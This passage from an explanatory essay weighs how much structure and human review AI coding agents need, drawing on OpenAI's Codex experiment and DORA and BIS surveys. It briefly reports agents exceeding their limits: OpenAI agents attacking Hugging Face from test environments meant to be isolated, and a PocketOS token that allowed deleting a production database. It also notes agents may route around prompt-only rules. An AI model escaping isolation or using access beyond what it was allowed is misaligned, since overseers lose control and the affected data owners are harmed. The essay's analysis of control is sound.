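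Lopopolo attributes the slow early progress to an underspecified environment, not to a lack of ability in Codex. The engineers therefore made more and more of the system legible to the agent. Codex could start its own copy of the application for each change, operate its screens, and search its logs and performance figures. This let it reproduce a fault, fix it and check the repair. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

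As the agent became able to check its own work, people checked less of it. Engineers may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. Few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo reasons that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce work much faster than people can read it.

The team could perhaps have read all the code, but this would have taken hours a day, and they chose to spend that time on other things. A million lines over about 105 working days is roughly 9,500 lines a day. At ten lines a minute, that would take nearly 16 hours, or a little over five hours each for three engineers and just over two hours each for seven. This is a low estimate, because agents also rewrote and deleted code.

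It did add a different kind of structure. The application has a fixed set of layers, and programs automatically reject code that connects them in a forbidden way. Lopopolo calls such constraints an early prerequisite for working with coding agents, although most companies would postpone them until they had hundreds of engineers. The account supports part of the thesis, because strict, automatically checked boundaries made it practical to give the agent more freedom. It also shows that this freedom can reduce human review.

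The result is hard to judge from outside. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that the measures concern the code's internal quality, and that the account doesn't describe how the team verified what the product does. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing AI can maintain code. Lopopolo says hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, but nobody knows how such code will hold up over years. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave much of that work to agents as well.

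Others also want people to review less. Nathen Harvey, who leads the research programme DORA, argued in his 2026 conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* that engineering leaders must move beyond bottlenecks such as code review.

The trade may be sensible for software in testing, because version control lets a team restore the old code. The refund shop can't assume that corrections will be easy, because some customers will keep money it paid them by mistake, however quickly the agent finds the error.

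Greater legibility would also give the shop's agent access to more information. An engineer might give it the whole payment log to diagnose failed refunds, and that log contains every customer's purchases. The shop should therefore decide separately what the agent may read and how much of its work people will check. If the manager reads ten randomly chosen refunds a day, a run of good results is a poor reason to stop, because the manager needs those checks to notice if the results change.

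### When an agent takes another route

A specification describes what one piece of software accepts, but it doesn't stop an agent from reaching the same money or data another way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so from test environments that should have been isolated. Someone might conclude from such cases that documenting interfaces is a distraction, and that the effort should go into confining agents so tightly that it doesn't matter what they try.

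The criticism is correct for rules that exist only in the prompt and for code checks that cover a single tool, such as a $200 limit inside `issue_refund`. Clear documentation may even help an agent find ways around them, so the agent shouldn't be able to read the overseer's map of the company's systems and credentials.

Isolating an agent can replace much of this structure when the agent needs nothing from outside. If an agent testing code on an isolated computer with invented data does damage there, its overseer can erase the computer. But an agent that pays refunds for a shop has to reach the payment service. The shop must decide which payments to allow, and a program can enforce that decision only if somebody has stated it precisely.

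Confining an agent also requires knowing the routes it could take. At PocketOS, nobody had noticed that a forgotten token could be used to delete the production database. A list of credentials and what each one allowed would have given the company a chance to notice the danger, but to stop the agent it would still have had to revoke the token or narrow its permissions.

### Do organisations with better systems gain more from AI?

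Survey evidence suggests that companies with good internal systems gain more from AI than companies with poor ones. If structure were becoming unnecessary, the two groups should gain about equally. The evidence comes from DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA is part of Google Cloud and has studied how companies deliver software for more than a decade.

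Respondents rated their employer's internal platform, the shared tools its developers use to build and run software. The score counted how many of 12 characteristics the platform had. Using more AI had a strong positive association with the organisation's performance where the score was high, and a negligible association where it was low. DORA found a similar pattern for internal data, which respondents rated for quality, accessibility and how far it was split between departments.

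This correlation has several possible explanations. Good platforms may help companies benefit from AI. Alternatively, well-managed companies may have both better platforms and better uses for AI, or successful companies may have more money to spend on platforms and AI. The respondents rated the platform, the data and the performance themselves, so people who like their employer may have rated all three highly. DORA found that a developer's overall impression of a platform strongly influenced the rating of each feature.

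DORA's summary describes seven practices, including good platforms and data, as "proven" to increase AI's benefits. But according to a note in the same document, the results are comparisons between respondents, and the researchers don't want to give false assurance about causes. So "proven" is too strong. The survey is some evidence that good systems matter, but it doesn't show how much a company would gain by improving its own.

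*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses a stronger design to study a related question. It covers more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. Productive firms may adopt AI sooner, so a simple comparison would not isolate AI's effect. The paper therefore matches each European firm with similar American ones and uses the American firms' adoption rates to estimate the effect. It finds that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, mostly in medium and large firms, and that investment in software, data and training matters for getting the full benefit. The finding about investment is less secure, because the method addresses firms' choice to adopt AI but not their choice of how much to invest in software and data.

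Neither study measured oversight. A company can become more productive while its agents make more mistakes, and some of DORA's results are consistent with this. AI use was associated with less stable software, meaning more releases that needed urgent repair or rework, and better platforms were associated with a small increase in instability. DORA suggests that teams take more risks when a platform makes failures easy to fix. Lopopolo gives the same reason for his team's lack of blocking checks.

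People who used AI heavily also reported more friction in their work where the platform was good. DORA tentatively attributes this to good platforms blocking inappropriate uses. If so, the friction could be a sign of control, but the survey didn't cover what the platforms had blocked. To test whether structure improves oversight, researchers would have to compare companies by how much harm their agents did, how soon somebody noticed it and how much of it the company reversed.
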